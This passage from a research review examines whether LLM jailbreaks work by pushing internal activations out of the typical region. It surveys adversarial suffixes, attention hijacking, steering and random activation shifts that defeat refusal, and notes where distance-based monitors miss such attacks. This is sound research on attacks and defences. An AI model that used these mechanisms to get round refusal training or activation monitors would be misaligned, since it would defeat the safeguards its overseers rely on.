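They then used this result to recover prompts from activations. Their algorithm, SipIt, tries different tokens in the first position until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered 20-token prompts from the small model GPT-2 without error.

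Mishra and colleagues ask the reverse question, whether every activation has a prompt that produces it. There are only countably many prompts, so they can produce only countably many activations, and no prompt produces the rest. The paper proves that steering almost surely yields an activation that no prompt produces. The proof covers random steering vectors and vectors computed as a difference of averages, like the refusal direction, even though the latter depend on the same weights as the activations. An attacker could choose a vector that makes the activations at one token match those from some prompt, but they would almost surely differ at the next token.

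The holes exist because tokens are discrete. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that if an attacker could feed a transformer any vectors at all, instead of the embeddings of real tokens, then some input would produce any chosen activation. In most modern transformers, each component normalises its input and adds its result to the residual stream, so it computes $g(x) = x + f(\text{LN}(x))$, where LN is the normalisation. To reach a target $y$, the attacker needs an $x$ that satisfies

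$$x = y - f(\text{LN}(x)).$$

Normalisation limits the size of $f$'s inputs, and therefore of its outputs. The right-hand side then maps a large enough ball into itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that this guarantee does not directly apply to prompts, because a user can only choose from a fixed list of embeddings.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used ten harmful requests for steering against refusal and ten other questions for steering towards an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt in every model. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt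 back, and the model gave its unsteered response to it.

The failure at the first token is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the activation there depends on a single token. In Llama, it can take only about 128,000 values, one for each vocabulary entry. A jailbreak has its effect at the end of a prompt, where the activation can take far more values.

In another test, the researchers placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request, and compared the resulting activations with the steered ones. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. The distance did not shrink in the other two models either. Llama could also copy a steered response word for word without reproducing the steered activations. So a model can produce the same behaviour, and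 even the same text, from quite different activations.

These results have little bearing on how far an activation is from the typical region. A real number picked at random is almost surely not a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, if someone shifts the activation of a recipe request by a millionth, almost surely no prompt produces the shifted activation, but it is still typical in any useful sense.

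The number of possible prompts is not enough to tell how close the nearest reachable point is. Llama's vocabulary allows about $10^{102}$ prompts of 20 tokens. If their activations were spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1, neighbours would be about 0.0001 apart in 25 dimensions but 0.94 apart in 4,000. For prompts of 1,000 tokens, the spacing in 4,000 dimensions would fall to 0.05. Real activations are not spread evenly, so finding the actual distances would require measuring them. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches for future work. Their theorems also do not cover models with rounded weights, although a 4-bit version of Llama gave similar experimental results.

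### Mismatched generalisation

Safety training covers much less text than pretraining, the initial training on a huge collection of documents. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that many jailbreaks exploit this difference. The paper uses the term mismatched generalisation for cases where a prompt is outside the distribution of the safety-training data but within the scope of the pretraining data. The model then understands the request but has not learned to refuse it in that form. The paper's main example is a request written in a text encoding that large models learn in pretraining. Another is a request translated into a different language.

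Such a prompt's activation lies outside the safety-trained region but can still be in the typical region, as long as the natural text used to define that region includes encoded or foreign text. Two researchers may therefore disagree about whether it is "off-manifold" only because they mean different regions. The off-manifold picture of jailbreaks requires the activation to leave the typical region, which evidence of mismatched generalisation alone does not show.

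Wei and colleagues define the mismatch for texts, and it may not carry over to activations. A model might translate an encoded request internally, so that its middle-layer activation is close to the one for the same request in plain English. The activation would then be in the safety-trained region, even though the text was nothing like the training examples. The model's compliance suggests that this does not fully happen, but only a measurement could show where the activation is.

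A jailbreak might also work without leaving the safety-trained region. Wei and colleagues describe a separate failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt pits the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The model may have refused the request many times before, but the pressure to comply is stronger.

Later work has refined the idea of coverage. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it in terms of the domains of language included in each stage of training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attack techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined. Evidently, safety training on each technique separately does not cover all the activations that combinations of them produce.

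### Unusual text and unusual activations

A prompt's text doesn't show whether its activations are typical, so the activations have to be measured. In some experiments, unnatural prompts also had unusual activations. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found that machine-generated prompts activate different units from human-written ones, even when the model's output is similar. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) examined gibberish prompts optimised by an automated search to make Llama 2 7B produce a chosen text. In a two-dimensional map of the last layer's activations, these prompts formed clusters separate from both natural prompts and random tokens. Such maps can distort distances, so the clusters show that the activations differ but not how far they are from typical ones.

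All four combinations in the table below are possible.

| | Typical activation | Atypical activation |
|---|---|---|
| **Fluent prompt** | A request for a soup recipe, or a reworded jailbreak that the model represents like one | A clear question in a language missing from the reference text |
| **Gibberish prompt** | An optimised suffix that gives the request the same activation as a harmless one | A machine-generated string that activates an unusual combination of units |

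The gibberish jailbreak that Arditi and colleagues studied may belong in the lower left, but they compared its activations with those from harmless prompts only along the refusal direction.

The same prompt can move between columns from one layer to the next. Before the first layer, each token's vector is just its embedding, plus position information in some models. A string of common tokens in a senseless order is therefore typical at that point if each token is viewed separately. It can become atypical only after attention combines the tokens. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that first-layer activations resemble random high-dimensional vectors and settle onto a structured, low-dimensional manifold only in deeper layers. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) isolates the effect of order by shuffling the tokens of natural prompts.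 Shuffling changes the dimension of the tokens' activations by an amount that depends on the layer.

Later layers can also make an unusual activation more normal. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, inserted artificial activations into the middle of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At first these activations grew or shrank in unusual ways from layer to layer, but over more layers their growth approached that of natural activations, which the researchers interpret as error correction. A jailbreak could therefore push an activation out of the typical region at one layer, and that activation could look ordinary ten layers later, so a measurement at one layer can't rule out a departure at another.

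Token position also affects whether an activation is an outlier. Some models, including Llama, send attention that is not needed elsewhere to the first token, and its activation can become very large. An activation that large is normal for a first token but would be an extreme outlier at any other position. A fair comparison uses the same position in every prompt, such as one of the fixed tokens that mark the start of the reply.

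### How to measure distance from the typical region

The simplest check compares the length and direction of two activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses it to test whether steering and similar changes had pushed Gemma 3's activations out of their natural range. The altered activations were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long as the originals and had a cosine similarity with them above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. To judge whether such differences are large, we need to know how much natural activations differ from each other. Most pairs of natural activations at the same positions had a cosine similarity between 0.997 and 1.000, so a value of 0.99 is lower than usual.

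Comparing activations by length and by direction can also give conflicting results. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether prompts with similar activations draw similarly harmful answers from fine-tuned models. For one version of Gemma 3, ordinary distance and cosine distance gave correlations with opposite signs. The activations had an average length of about 62,000 and pointed in nearly the same direction, so ordinary distance mostly measured differences in length.

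Another approach fits a flat subspace to natural activations, usually from the directions in which they vary most, and asks how much of a displacement falls outside it. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the share of a displacement $\delta$ outside it is

$$\frac{\lVert \delta - UU^\top \delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

As with images, this share needs a baseline. If the subspace has 200 of the space's 4,096 dimensions, a random displacement has an average share of 95% outside it, so a jailbreak with the same share has moved off the subspace no more than chance would predict. The share also doesn't measure how far the activation moved.

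Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much natural activations vary in each direction. For a mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Suppose activations vary in only two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 in one and 0.1 in the other. A step of Euclidean length 1 from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of $1/10 = 0.1$ in the first direction and $1/0.1 = 10$ in the second. The first step ends among typical activations, while the second ends ten standard deviations from the mean, where natural activations almost never occur.

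With thousands of directions, even the second step can be hard to notice. In a Gaussian cloud of 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation has a Mahalanobis distance of about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ from the mean, because it deviates by about one standard deviation in every direction. Moving it a further ten standard deviations in one direction raises this to about $\sqrt{4096 + 100} \approx 64.8$. The change is barely visible because natural activations already vary by about 0.7 around 64. In 200 dimensions, the same step would raise the distance from 14.1 to 17.3, an increase of more than four times the natural variation. The number of directions a researcher keeps can therefore determine whether a jailbreak looks abnormal. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) keeps 200 and adds a penalty for whatever lies outside them.

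Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the cloud of activations has a simple shape. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by drawing artificial activations from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as natural ones. Mahalanobis distance can barely distinguish the two sets, because it uses only the mean and covariance to describe the cloud. But natural activations usually grew longer as they passed through the model's layers, while artificial ones tended to shrink. At the best layer of each model, a threshold on this growth separated them with a score of 0.965 to 0.997. The score is the probability that the test ranks a random natural activation above a random artificial one, so 0.5 is guessing. An attack that produced activations like the artificial ones would pass a check based on Mahalanobis distance even though they are not typical.

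Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far an activation is from the closest one in a sample of natural text, which requires no assumption about shape. The result depends on the sample's size, and any kind of text missing from the sample will look abnormal. A variant fits a small flat subspace to only the nearest neighbours, which allows for a curved manifold. One can also train a generative model on natural activations, such as the diffusion model that Liu and Chen cite, and measure how likely an activation is under it. But the most likely point is not always typical, since the density of the Gaussian cloud above is highest at the mean and almost every activation is about 64 standard deviations away from it.

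None of these measures shows whether a departure from the manifold affects the model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless departures from ones that activate pathways the model never uses on natural inputs. For example, if the next step multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ changes nothing, however large $v$ is.

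Liu and Chen tested whether distance can tell the two apart. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when someone altered the activations. They then used distance to try to identify which of the alterations that produced the intended answer had worked through a hidden pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, because the alterations that used a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the rest. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.82 in one setting and 0.32 in another. For jailbreaks, this means that a large distance does not prove that leaving the typical region caused the model to comply, nor does a small distance prove that the model processed the prompt normally.

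### Three hard cases

The activations from a harmful request in Greek are reachable, but they may be outside the safety-trained region if nearly all the safety training examples were in English. Whether they are typical depends on the reference text and the measure. Finlayson and colleagues found that Llama's English, Chinese and Greek activations each occupy their own basin, an area where the layers draw nearby activations closer together. The English basin was by far the largest.

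Suppose that along one direction, English activations have mean 0, Greek activations have mean 20, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If 1% of the reference text is Greek, the combined standard deviation is about 2.2, and an average Greek activation is 8.9 standard deviations from the combined mean. A Mahalanobis threshold would flag nearly all Greek text. Nearest-neighbour distance would be normal for this text, because the reference sample includes other Greek activations close by. If half the reference text is Greek, Mahalanobis distance puts both languages about one standard deviation from the mean, but it gives the lowest possible distance, 0, to the empty point halfway between them.

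Fluent text with unprecedented content is harder to classify. Every new prompt almost surely produces an activation that no earlier prompt has produced, so being new isn't enough to put an activation outside the typical region. New activations can also be very close to old ones. Among 100,000 prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the closest pair of activations in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last.

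Whether familiar parts still fit together in a new combination may matter more. Grant and colleagues give an example in which natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the other gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that some such combination leaves the manifold unless the manifold is a box aligned with the coordinates. A jailbreak that puts a familiar harmful request in a familiar but unrelated format might do something similar. The combination stays in the typical region if the model represents request and format independently, but it may leave that region if natural text ties them together.

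The average of two natural activations almost surely matches no prompt, by the same reasoning as for steered activations. Whether it is typical depends on what lies between the two. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from bell curves with different means. The model learned to predict each curve, and its activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curved path. The researchers then moved activations for 300 in a straight line, halfway to those for 700. The model should have predicted a curve centred on 500 with the same width as before, but its prediction was much wider. The straight line had cut across the bend in the path and left the manifold.

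Finlayson and colleagues found a similar gap between unrelated pieces of ordinary text. The layers compress the space around each activation and stretch the space between them, which forms a barrier. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) looks for such barriers between stable regions by moving from one prompt's activation to another's in 50 small steps and measuring how much the output changes. Two activations in the same stable region could have an ordinary average.

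Mahalanobis distance can miss the gap. In the Gaussian cloud of 4,096 dimensions, the average of two independent activations is about 45 from the mean, compared with 64 for each original. A monitor that flags only large distances would rate the average as more normal than any natural activation.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for activations from refusals and another for activations from compliant answers. When they moved the activation for the first token of a reply to a harmless question into the refusal basin, the model refused. They mapped only a few requests, and they steered the activation instead of changing the prompt. But if the pattern is general, activations on both sides of the boundary between refusing and complying are typical, and a prompt could move an activation across it without making the activation unusual.

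## The case that jailbreaks leave the manifold

The off-manifold picture fits optimised suffixes better than it fits any other jailbreak. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Optimised suffixes are text that hardly anyone would write.
2. Improbable text produces activations outside the typical region.
3. The model never learned to refuse in that part of activation space.
4. The model complies for that reason.

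The argument doesn't cover reworded jailbreaks, which are fluent. Even for suffixes, it fails if any premise is false. The last premise is a causal claim, which distance alone cannot establish.

### How improbable the suffixes are

*Talking Nonsense* gives the clearest measurement. Its gibberish prompts were 20 optimised tokens with no request attached, and Llama 2 7B assigned those tokens a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 120,000, given the tokens before them. The figure was about 1 in 100,000 for random tokens and about 1 in 60 for the tokens of natural prompts. The optimised strings were slightly more ordered than random ones, since each token was a little easier to predict from the one before.

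Simple counts support the same conclusion as a model's probabilities, which might be unreliable for text this strange. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* (2024) counts pairs of adjacent tokens in a trillion tokens of text and finds that a standard attack on Llama 2 7B relies heavily on pairs that never occur there. *Between the Bars*, a short workshop paper from 2024, compares optimised jailbreaks with prompts of very similar meaning and still finds the jailbreaks highly out of distribution. The paper is too slight to be strong evidence alone, but its result on this point matches those of the larger studies.

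The search ends in gibberish because very few strings read like natural text. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens. If natural text has about 60 plausible choices for each token, only about $60^{20} \approx 10^{36}$ of those strings are readable, or roughly one in $10^{54}$. A search that selects strings only for their effect on the model will almost never end on a readable one, unless readable strings work far better than the rest.

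### Whether improbable text gives atypical activations

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran 32,507 prompts through Vicuna 7B and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. Of these prompts, 20,000 were benign, 8,556 were plain harmful requests and 3,951 were jailbreaks made with seven methods.

They used more prompts because earlier studies, with about 100 or fewer of each type, had reached contradictory conclusions. When they repeated one analysis with 100 prompts per type, a straight line separated harmful from benign prompts, and most jailbreaks fell on the benign side. With thousands of benign and harmful prompts, no straight line separated the two groups, and half the jailbreaks lay with the harmful prompts. In a second analysis, the jailbreaks lay close to the benign prompts with 60 prompts per type, but apart from both groups with 500.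 In a third, they lay between the two groups with 60 per type and on the harmful side with 500.

The small samples were evidently misleading, but the larger ones disagree with each other. The three analyses used different layers and different methods of reducing thousands of dimensions to a plot, and those choices seem to affect the results, as does the number of prompts.

For the full survey, Gao and colleagues used a projection designed to preserve the distances between all pairs of points. In most layers, harmful and benign prompts overlapped, while jailbreaks formed their own regions, which overlapped little with harmful requests. The shift began in the first layers and was largest in the early and middle ones.

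Jailbreaks may occupy their own region in such a picture only because their format is unusual. For example, one of the seven methods hides words in ASCII art, and prompts full of ASCII art would probably cluster together even if their requests were harmless. One method also supplied 47% of the jailbreaks, and every jailbreak started from the same collection of harmful requests. Ruling out format would have required the survey to include harmless requests written in the same formats.

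Gao and colleagues also measured distance in the full activation space. They drew a ball containing 80% of the harmful requests, and fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations lay inside it. This shows only that most of the jailbreaks left the region of plain harmful requests, which is closer to the safety-trained region than to the typical one. A jailbreak whose activations resembled those of benign prompts would leave that region too, and they describe jailbreak activations in the middle layers as closer to benign ones.

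*Between the Bars* controls for content better, since its baseline prompts are close in meaning to the jailbreaks. Unsupervised methods can still separate the activations of the two groups. But they could probably also separate recipes in French from recipes in English, and both are typical text.

Another way to control for format is to compare successful and failed jailbreaks of the same kind. Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, added optimised suffixes to 800 harmful requests and gave them to Llama 3.2 1B, which refused 752 and complied with 47. Xu averaged the activations over the first eight tokens of each reply and measured the distance to the five nearest examples of each type.

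Complying replies were about as far from other complying replies (2.98) as from refusals (2.91). Refusals were close together, at 1.33, but benign replies were 2.90 from their own nearest neighbours. So the complying replies were scattered, but hardly more isolated than ordinary answers, even though Xu had only 33 of them to use as a reference. A detector based on the difference between a reply's distances to complying replies and to refusals still ranked a complying reply above a refusal 96% of the time. However, these activations come from the reply, so they partly reflect the different words that begin refusals and answers.

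### What a suffix does to the last tokens

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, looked at how the model builds the activation instead of where the activation ends up. At each layer, attention adds a vector $Y$ to the last token before the reply, and $Y$ is the sum of contributions from all the tokens up to that point. If $Y_T$ is the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix, the group's dominance is

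$$D_T = \frac{\langle Y_T, Y \rangle}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}.$$

The groups' scores add up to 1, so if the suffix scores 0.9, nearly everything that attention adds at that layer comes from the suffix and very little from the harmful request.

The researchers compared optimised suffixes with five other kinds on 30 harmful requests to Gemma 2 2B. The other kinds were random characters or words, irrelevant natural text, formatting instructions, forceful instructions to begin with a greeting, and a handwritten jailbreak. Optimised suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind. They also stood out from suffixes that were dominant on benign requests.

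This is better evidence than a cluster in a picture, because all the suffixes followed the same requests and several of the comparison suffixes were also strange text. It shows that the model processes optimised suffixes in an unusual way, but the result may still be normal, because an abnormal mixture of contributions can add up to a normal total. If a suffix contributes 9 and a request 1, the sum is the same as if each contributed 5.

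### Shifts along the refusal direction and across it

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, split the effect of a suffix into two parts. If $a$ is the activation of a request alone and $a'$ its activation with the suffix, the push away from refusal is

$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = \langle a, r \rangle - \langle a', r \rangle,$$

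where $r$ is the refusal direction. The orthogonal shift is the length of what remains of $a' - a$ after removing its component along $r$.

They produced 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 pairs per model. They used logistic regression to predict whether a suffix would work, based on these two quantities and how strongly the request alone aligned with the refusal direction. The regression also allowed for some requests being easier to jailbreak than others and some suffixes being stronger.

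The table shows their coefficients as odds ratios. A value of 13 means that a one-standard-deviation increase multiplies the odds of success by 13, and a value below 1 means that the increase lowers them. In the columns marked "jointly", the other quantities are held at their averages.

| | Push, alone | Orthogonal shift, alone | Push, jointly | Orthogonal shift, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13 | 4.2 | 21 | 1.3 |
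| Vicuna 13B | 18 | 1.1 | 32 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35 | 13 | 37 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

On its own, a larger orthogonal shift predicts more success in all four models. But a suffix that moves the activation a long way probably tends to increase both the orthogonal shift and the push, so the push may explain this association. When the regression includes both, the push has a much larger effect than the orthogonal shift in three of the models, and a larger orthogonal shift predicts less success in Vicuna and Llama 2.

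A large orthogonal shift also doesn't show that an activation has left the manifold. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all of a random displacement is orthogonal to any one direction. Changing a prompt's subject from soup to tax law would also produce a large orthogonal shift, yet the activation would stay in a normal region. The study shows that suffixes change far more than one coordinate, but showing that this change is atypical would require comparing it with the changes that ordinary additions to a prompt produce.

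The evidence that optimised suffixes are improbable text is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they push activations out of the typical region. The activations clearly differ from those for plain harmful requests, and the model's attention is unusual, but these experiments did not measure how far the activations are from those for a broad sample of natural text.

### Refusal where the model never learned it

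*Talking Nonsense* offers indirect evidence that refusal would be missing if activations left the typical region. The researchers searched for gibberish prompts that made Llama 2 7B write particular sentences. They succeeded for 55% of toxic sentences, compared with 40% of Wikipedia sentences, 29% of news titles and 20% of business email sentences. They took this to mean that the model lacks alignment for prompts outside its training distribution.

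The order alone is weak evidence, because short and predictable sentences were easier to obtain whatever their content. A comparison with natural prompts gives stronger evidence. When told plainly to repeat a sentence, the model gave each token an average probability of about 0.08 for toxic sentences and 0.15 for Wikipedia sentences. After gibberish prompts, the averages were 0.62 for toxic sentences and 0.55 for Wikipedia. Safety training should make a model more resistant to producing toxic text, and this extra resistance appeared with plain requests but not with gibberish.

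The same paper also contains evidence that training on ordinary text can carry over to gibberish, weakening responses to inputs that the training examples never covered. One version of Llama 2 7B had been fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. Gibberish prompts drew facts about the books from the original model 66% of the time, but from the fine-tuned version only 36% of the time.

A more direct approach is to move the activations of a harmful request out of the typical region on purpose and see whether the model still refuses. Gao and colleagues did this by adding a random shift at one layer,

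$$a \leftarrow a + \rho\, u,$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\rho$ is the distance. With no shift, Vicuna 7B refused more than 99% of the harmful requests. As $\rho$ grew, the refusal rate fell, slowly at first and then sharply over a narrow range, which at the first layer was between 10 and 20. The researchers took the sharp drop as the edge of a "safety boundary", and found that it lay further out in deeper layers.

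Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in *The Rogue Scalpel*. They added the same random vector to the activations of nearly every prompt and reply token at one layer, and set its length as a multiple of the average activation's length. This raised compliance with 100 harmful requests from zero in every model to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

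The main test shifted activations in 1,000 random directions for every request. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 0.75 times as long as the average activation, which reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than 1%. The shifted model complied 4.6% of the time. Qwen 2.5 7B, with a shift 0.5 times as long as its average activation, complied 3.8% of the time.

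These shifts are very large compared with natural variation. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any activation, so a shift of 0.75 makes the activation about $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$ times as long and gives it a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original. But a random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of only 1/64 of its length along any one direction, so the shift moves the activation along the refusal direction by about 1% of the activation's original length. The compliance must come mostly from movement in other directions and from how later layers process it.

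### How the scoring changes the result

The two studies treat incoherent replies in opposite ways. Gao and colleagues searched each reply for set phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counted any reply without one as a successful jailbreak. Korznikov and colleagues used a language model as a judge and instructed it to classify incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical replies as safe. When people checked 100 replies that the judge had called harmful, they agreed with it on 94.

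Suppose a large shift leaves a model producing 90% nonsense, 5% refusals and 5% harmful answers. The first method would give a jailbreak rate of 95%, and the second would give 5%. The steep drop that Gao and colleagues found might therefore be partly due to Vicuna no longer writing sensible sentences. Their sample replies to one request for malicious code suggest a mixture of compliance and incoherence. The model refused normally at a distance of 5 and complied in a casual style at 30. At 80 it declined in a broken sentence, and at 100 it began a slide presentation on the subject.

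In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, Falcon 3 7B's compliance with one request peaked at 3% and then fell as the shift grew, because more of the output became nonsense. If they had measured compliance by searching for refusal phrases, the rate would probably have kept rising. Their method estimates the rate of usable harmful answers more cautiously, but it can miss a loss of refusal if the model stops writing coherently at the same time.

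Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, ran the same test as Korznikov and colleagues and obtained a far higher rate on one model.

| | Gao and colleagues | Gu and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Length of the random shift | Increased in steps | As long as the activation | 0.75 of the average activation |
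| Layer | Four layers, one at a time | Every layer, one at a time | The middle layer |
| What counts as success | No refusal phrase in the reply | A judge model finds the reply unsafe | A judge model finds it harmful and coherent |
| Result | Refusal falls sharply from over 99% | 41% success at the worst layer | 4.6% success |

Some of the gap between 41% and 4.6% comes from the longer shift and from choosing the worst layer after seeing the results. The two teams also used different requests and judges, so neither figure is a general rate at which refusal fails off the manifold. Gu and colleagues also report that, for 96% of requests, refusal failed at one or more layers. Testing many layers makes a high figure likely. If refusal had an independent 5% chance of failing at each of the 32 layers, it would fail at least once for 81% of requests.

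### What the random shifts show about refusal

All three studies indicate that refusal can fail when activations move to regions that neither safety training nor ordinary text covers, but they don't show that refusal is absent there. In the main test by Korznikov and colleagues, Llama gave no usable harmful answer in more than 95% of attempts, although every shifted activation was far outside the natural range. Refusal was perhaps more fragile than general knowledge, which hardly declined. But the two are hard to compare, because a multiple-choice question takes one correct token, while a refusal has to hold for the whole reply.

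The result also depended heavily on the request. Llama's compliance rate was 13% for requests involving fraud and deception but 0.1% for those involving sexual content or economic harm, even though the random shifts were the same length for every category. If models never refused outside the region of natural text, these rates should be similar. The differences suggest that some requests start closer to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a random shift more often carries them across it.

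Directions that were not random had a similar effect. Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into components that people can often interpret, such as the use of a particular language. Moving Llama's activations along these directions, at a somewhat later layer, produced the same overall compliance as random directions, 4.6%. On a single request, at the same layer and strength, compliance was 1 to 4 percentage points higher than with random directions. The most harmful components had almost no alignment with the refusal direction, and some represented harmless concepts such as brand identity. Since the autoencoder learns its directions from real activations, activations on natural text probably vary along them too, though usually by less than the researchers added.

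Depth mattered too. Gao and colleagues needed longer shifts in deeper layers, perhaps only because activations there are longer. But Korznikov and colleagues adjusted for length and still found late layers much less vulnerable than middle ones. A shift in the middle layers can disturb the steps that produce a refusal, but the model may have completed most of those steps by the late layers.

### Whether leaving the region is what defeats refusal

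The random-shift experiments show at most that leaving the typical region can be enough to defeat refusal. They don't show that text jailbreaks work this way, since refusal could also fail for other reasons. The researchers added the shifts directly to the activations, and Mishra and colleagues proved that steered activations almost surely don't match those produced by any prompt. A jailbreak prompt also doesn't shift activations at random, because someone searched for a prompt that had the desired effect.

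The direction of the push matters a great deal. When Gu and colleagues replaced the random vector with one calculated to favour a harmful reply, success on Llama 3.1 8B at the worst layer doubled from 41% to 82%. Both vectors were normalised in the same way, so distance from normal cannot account for the difference. Regressions by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues also suggest that direction matters. A push against the refusal direction predicted success much better than the size of the shift in all other directions, except in Llama 3.2, where the gap was smaller.

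Improbable text also often fails to defeat refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that a random suffix left the activations strongly aligned with the refusal direction, though it was as meaningless as the optimised suffix. In *Talking Nonsense*, removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of the successful gibberish prompts fail, although the altered prompts were still gibberish and presumably about as improbable as before. *Talking Nonsense* counted a prompt as successful only if the model wrote an exact sentence, which is a stricter test than getting any harmful answer. Even so, it is hard to see why one token would matter so much if the prompts worked because they were improbable.

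Ben-Tov and colleagues located the cause more precisely. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked the attention that carries information from the suffix to the fixed tokens just before the reply, and almost all of the jailbreaks then failed. They also paired successful and failed attacks on the same request and copied the attention outputs at those fixed tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, which made most of the failed attacks succeed. The jailbreaks therefore depend mostly on a few activations at the end of the prompt. The experiments don't settle whether those activations work because they are abnormal or because they resemble those of a harmless request, since copying them would work in either case.

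Gao and colleagues' defence provides another test, because it moved the activations of every type of jailbreak back inside their ball of harmful requests. On Vicuna 7B, it raised the refusal rate for suffixes optimised for each request from 5% to 98%, as one would expect if leaving the ball was the problem. But for AutoDAN, a method that produces readable jailbreaks, the rate rose only from 2.5% to 21%, even though those activations were back inside the ball too. Either the ball is too crude a picture of where the model refuses, or being outside it was not the main reason that AutoDAN's jailbreaks worked.

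*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025) reports that a jailbreak transfers better between models that represent text similarly, and that training one model to imitate another's replies to benign prompts makes transfer more likely. The paper concludes that jailbreaks do more than exploit a failure of safety training to generalise out of distribution. If jailbreaks depended only on quirks in regions that natural text never reaches, training on benign replies would be less likely to increase transfer. But this training might make the two models more alike everywhere, including in those regions.

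### Suffixes as features

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) instead propose that a suffix overrides refusal by strongly activating something the model learned from ordinary data. Their explanation extends the idea of Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial changes to images contain real features.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues used only harmless questions and answers to find one suffix that made a model reply in verse and another that made it reply point by point. On Llama 2 7B, both suffixes produced the intended format for close to 90% of new harmless questions. They then added the suffixes to 520 harmful requests. The verse suffix never produced a harmful answer, but the point-by-point suffix did 68% of the time. On Mistral 7B, which had weaker safety training, the rates were 67% for verse and 88% for point-by-point replies.

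The contrast between the two suffixes on Llama 2 is awkward for the off-manifold account. The same search produced both, and both had a strong effect on harmless questions, but they induced different features and only one defeated refusal. This result fits better with the conflict that Wei and colleagues describe between following instructions and refusing, since a refusal may be easier to write in verse than as a numbered list of steps.

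Zhao and colleagues also compared the final activation for a request plus suffix with the activations for each alone, using suffixes made of freely chosen vectors instead of real tokens. With the verse suffix, the combined activation correlated at 0.95 with the activation for the harmful request alone. With the point-by-point suffix, it correlated at 0.78 with the activation for the suffix alone. This agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that successful suffixes crowd out the request, though no user could type a prompt containing those vectors.

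The explanation is less certain for suffixes found by searching for text that elicits harmful answers. When Zhao and colleagues added such suffixes to harmless questions, some produced replies in a recognisable style, such as simple computer programs or constant repetition, but others produced no identifiable style. The researchers acknowledge that the latter suffixes may contain no feature, or one that people fail to recognise.

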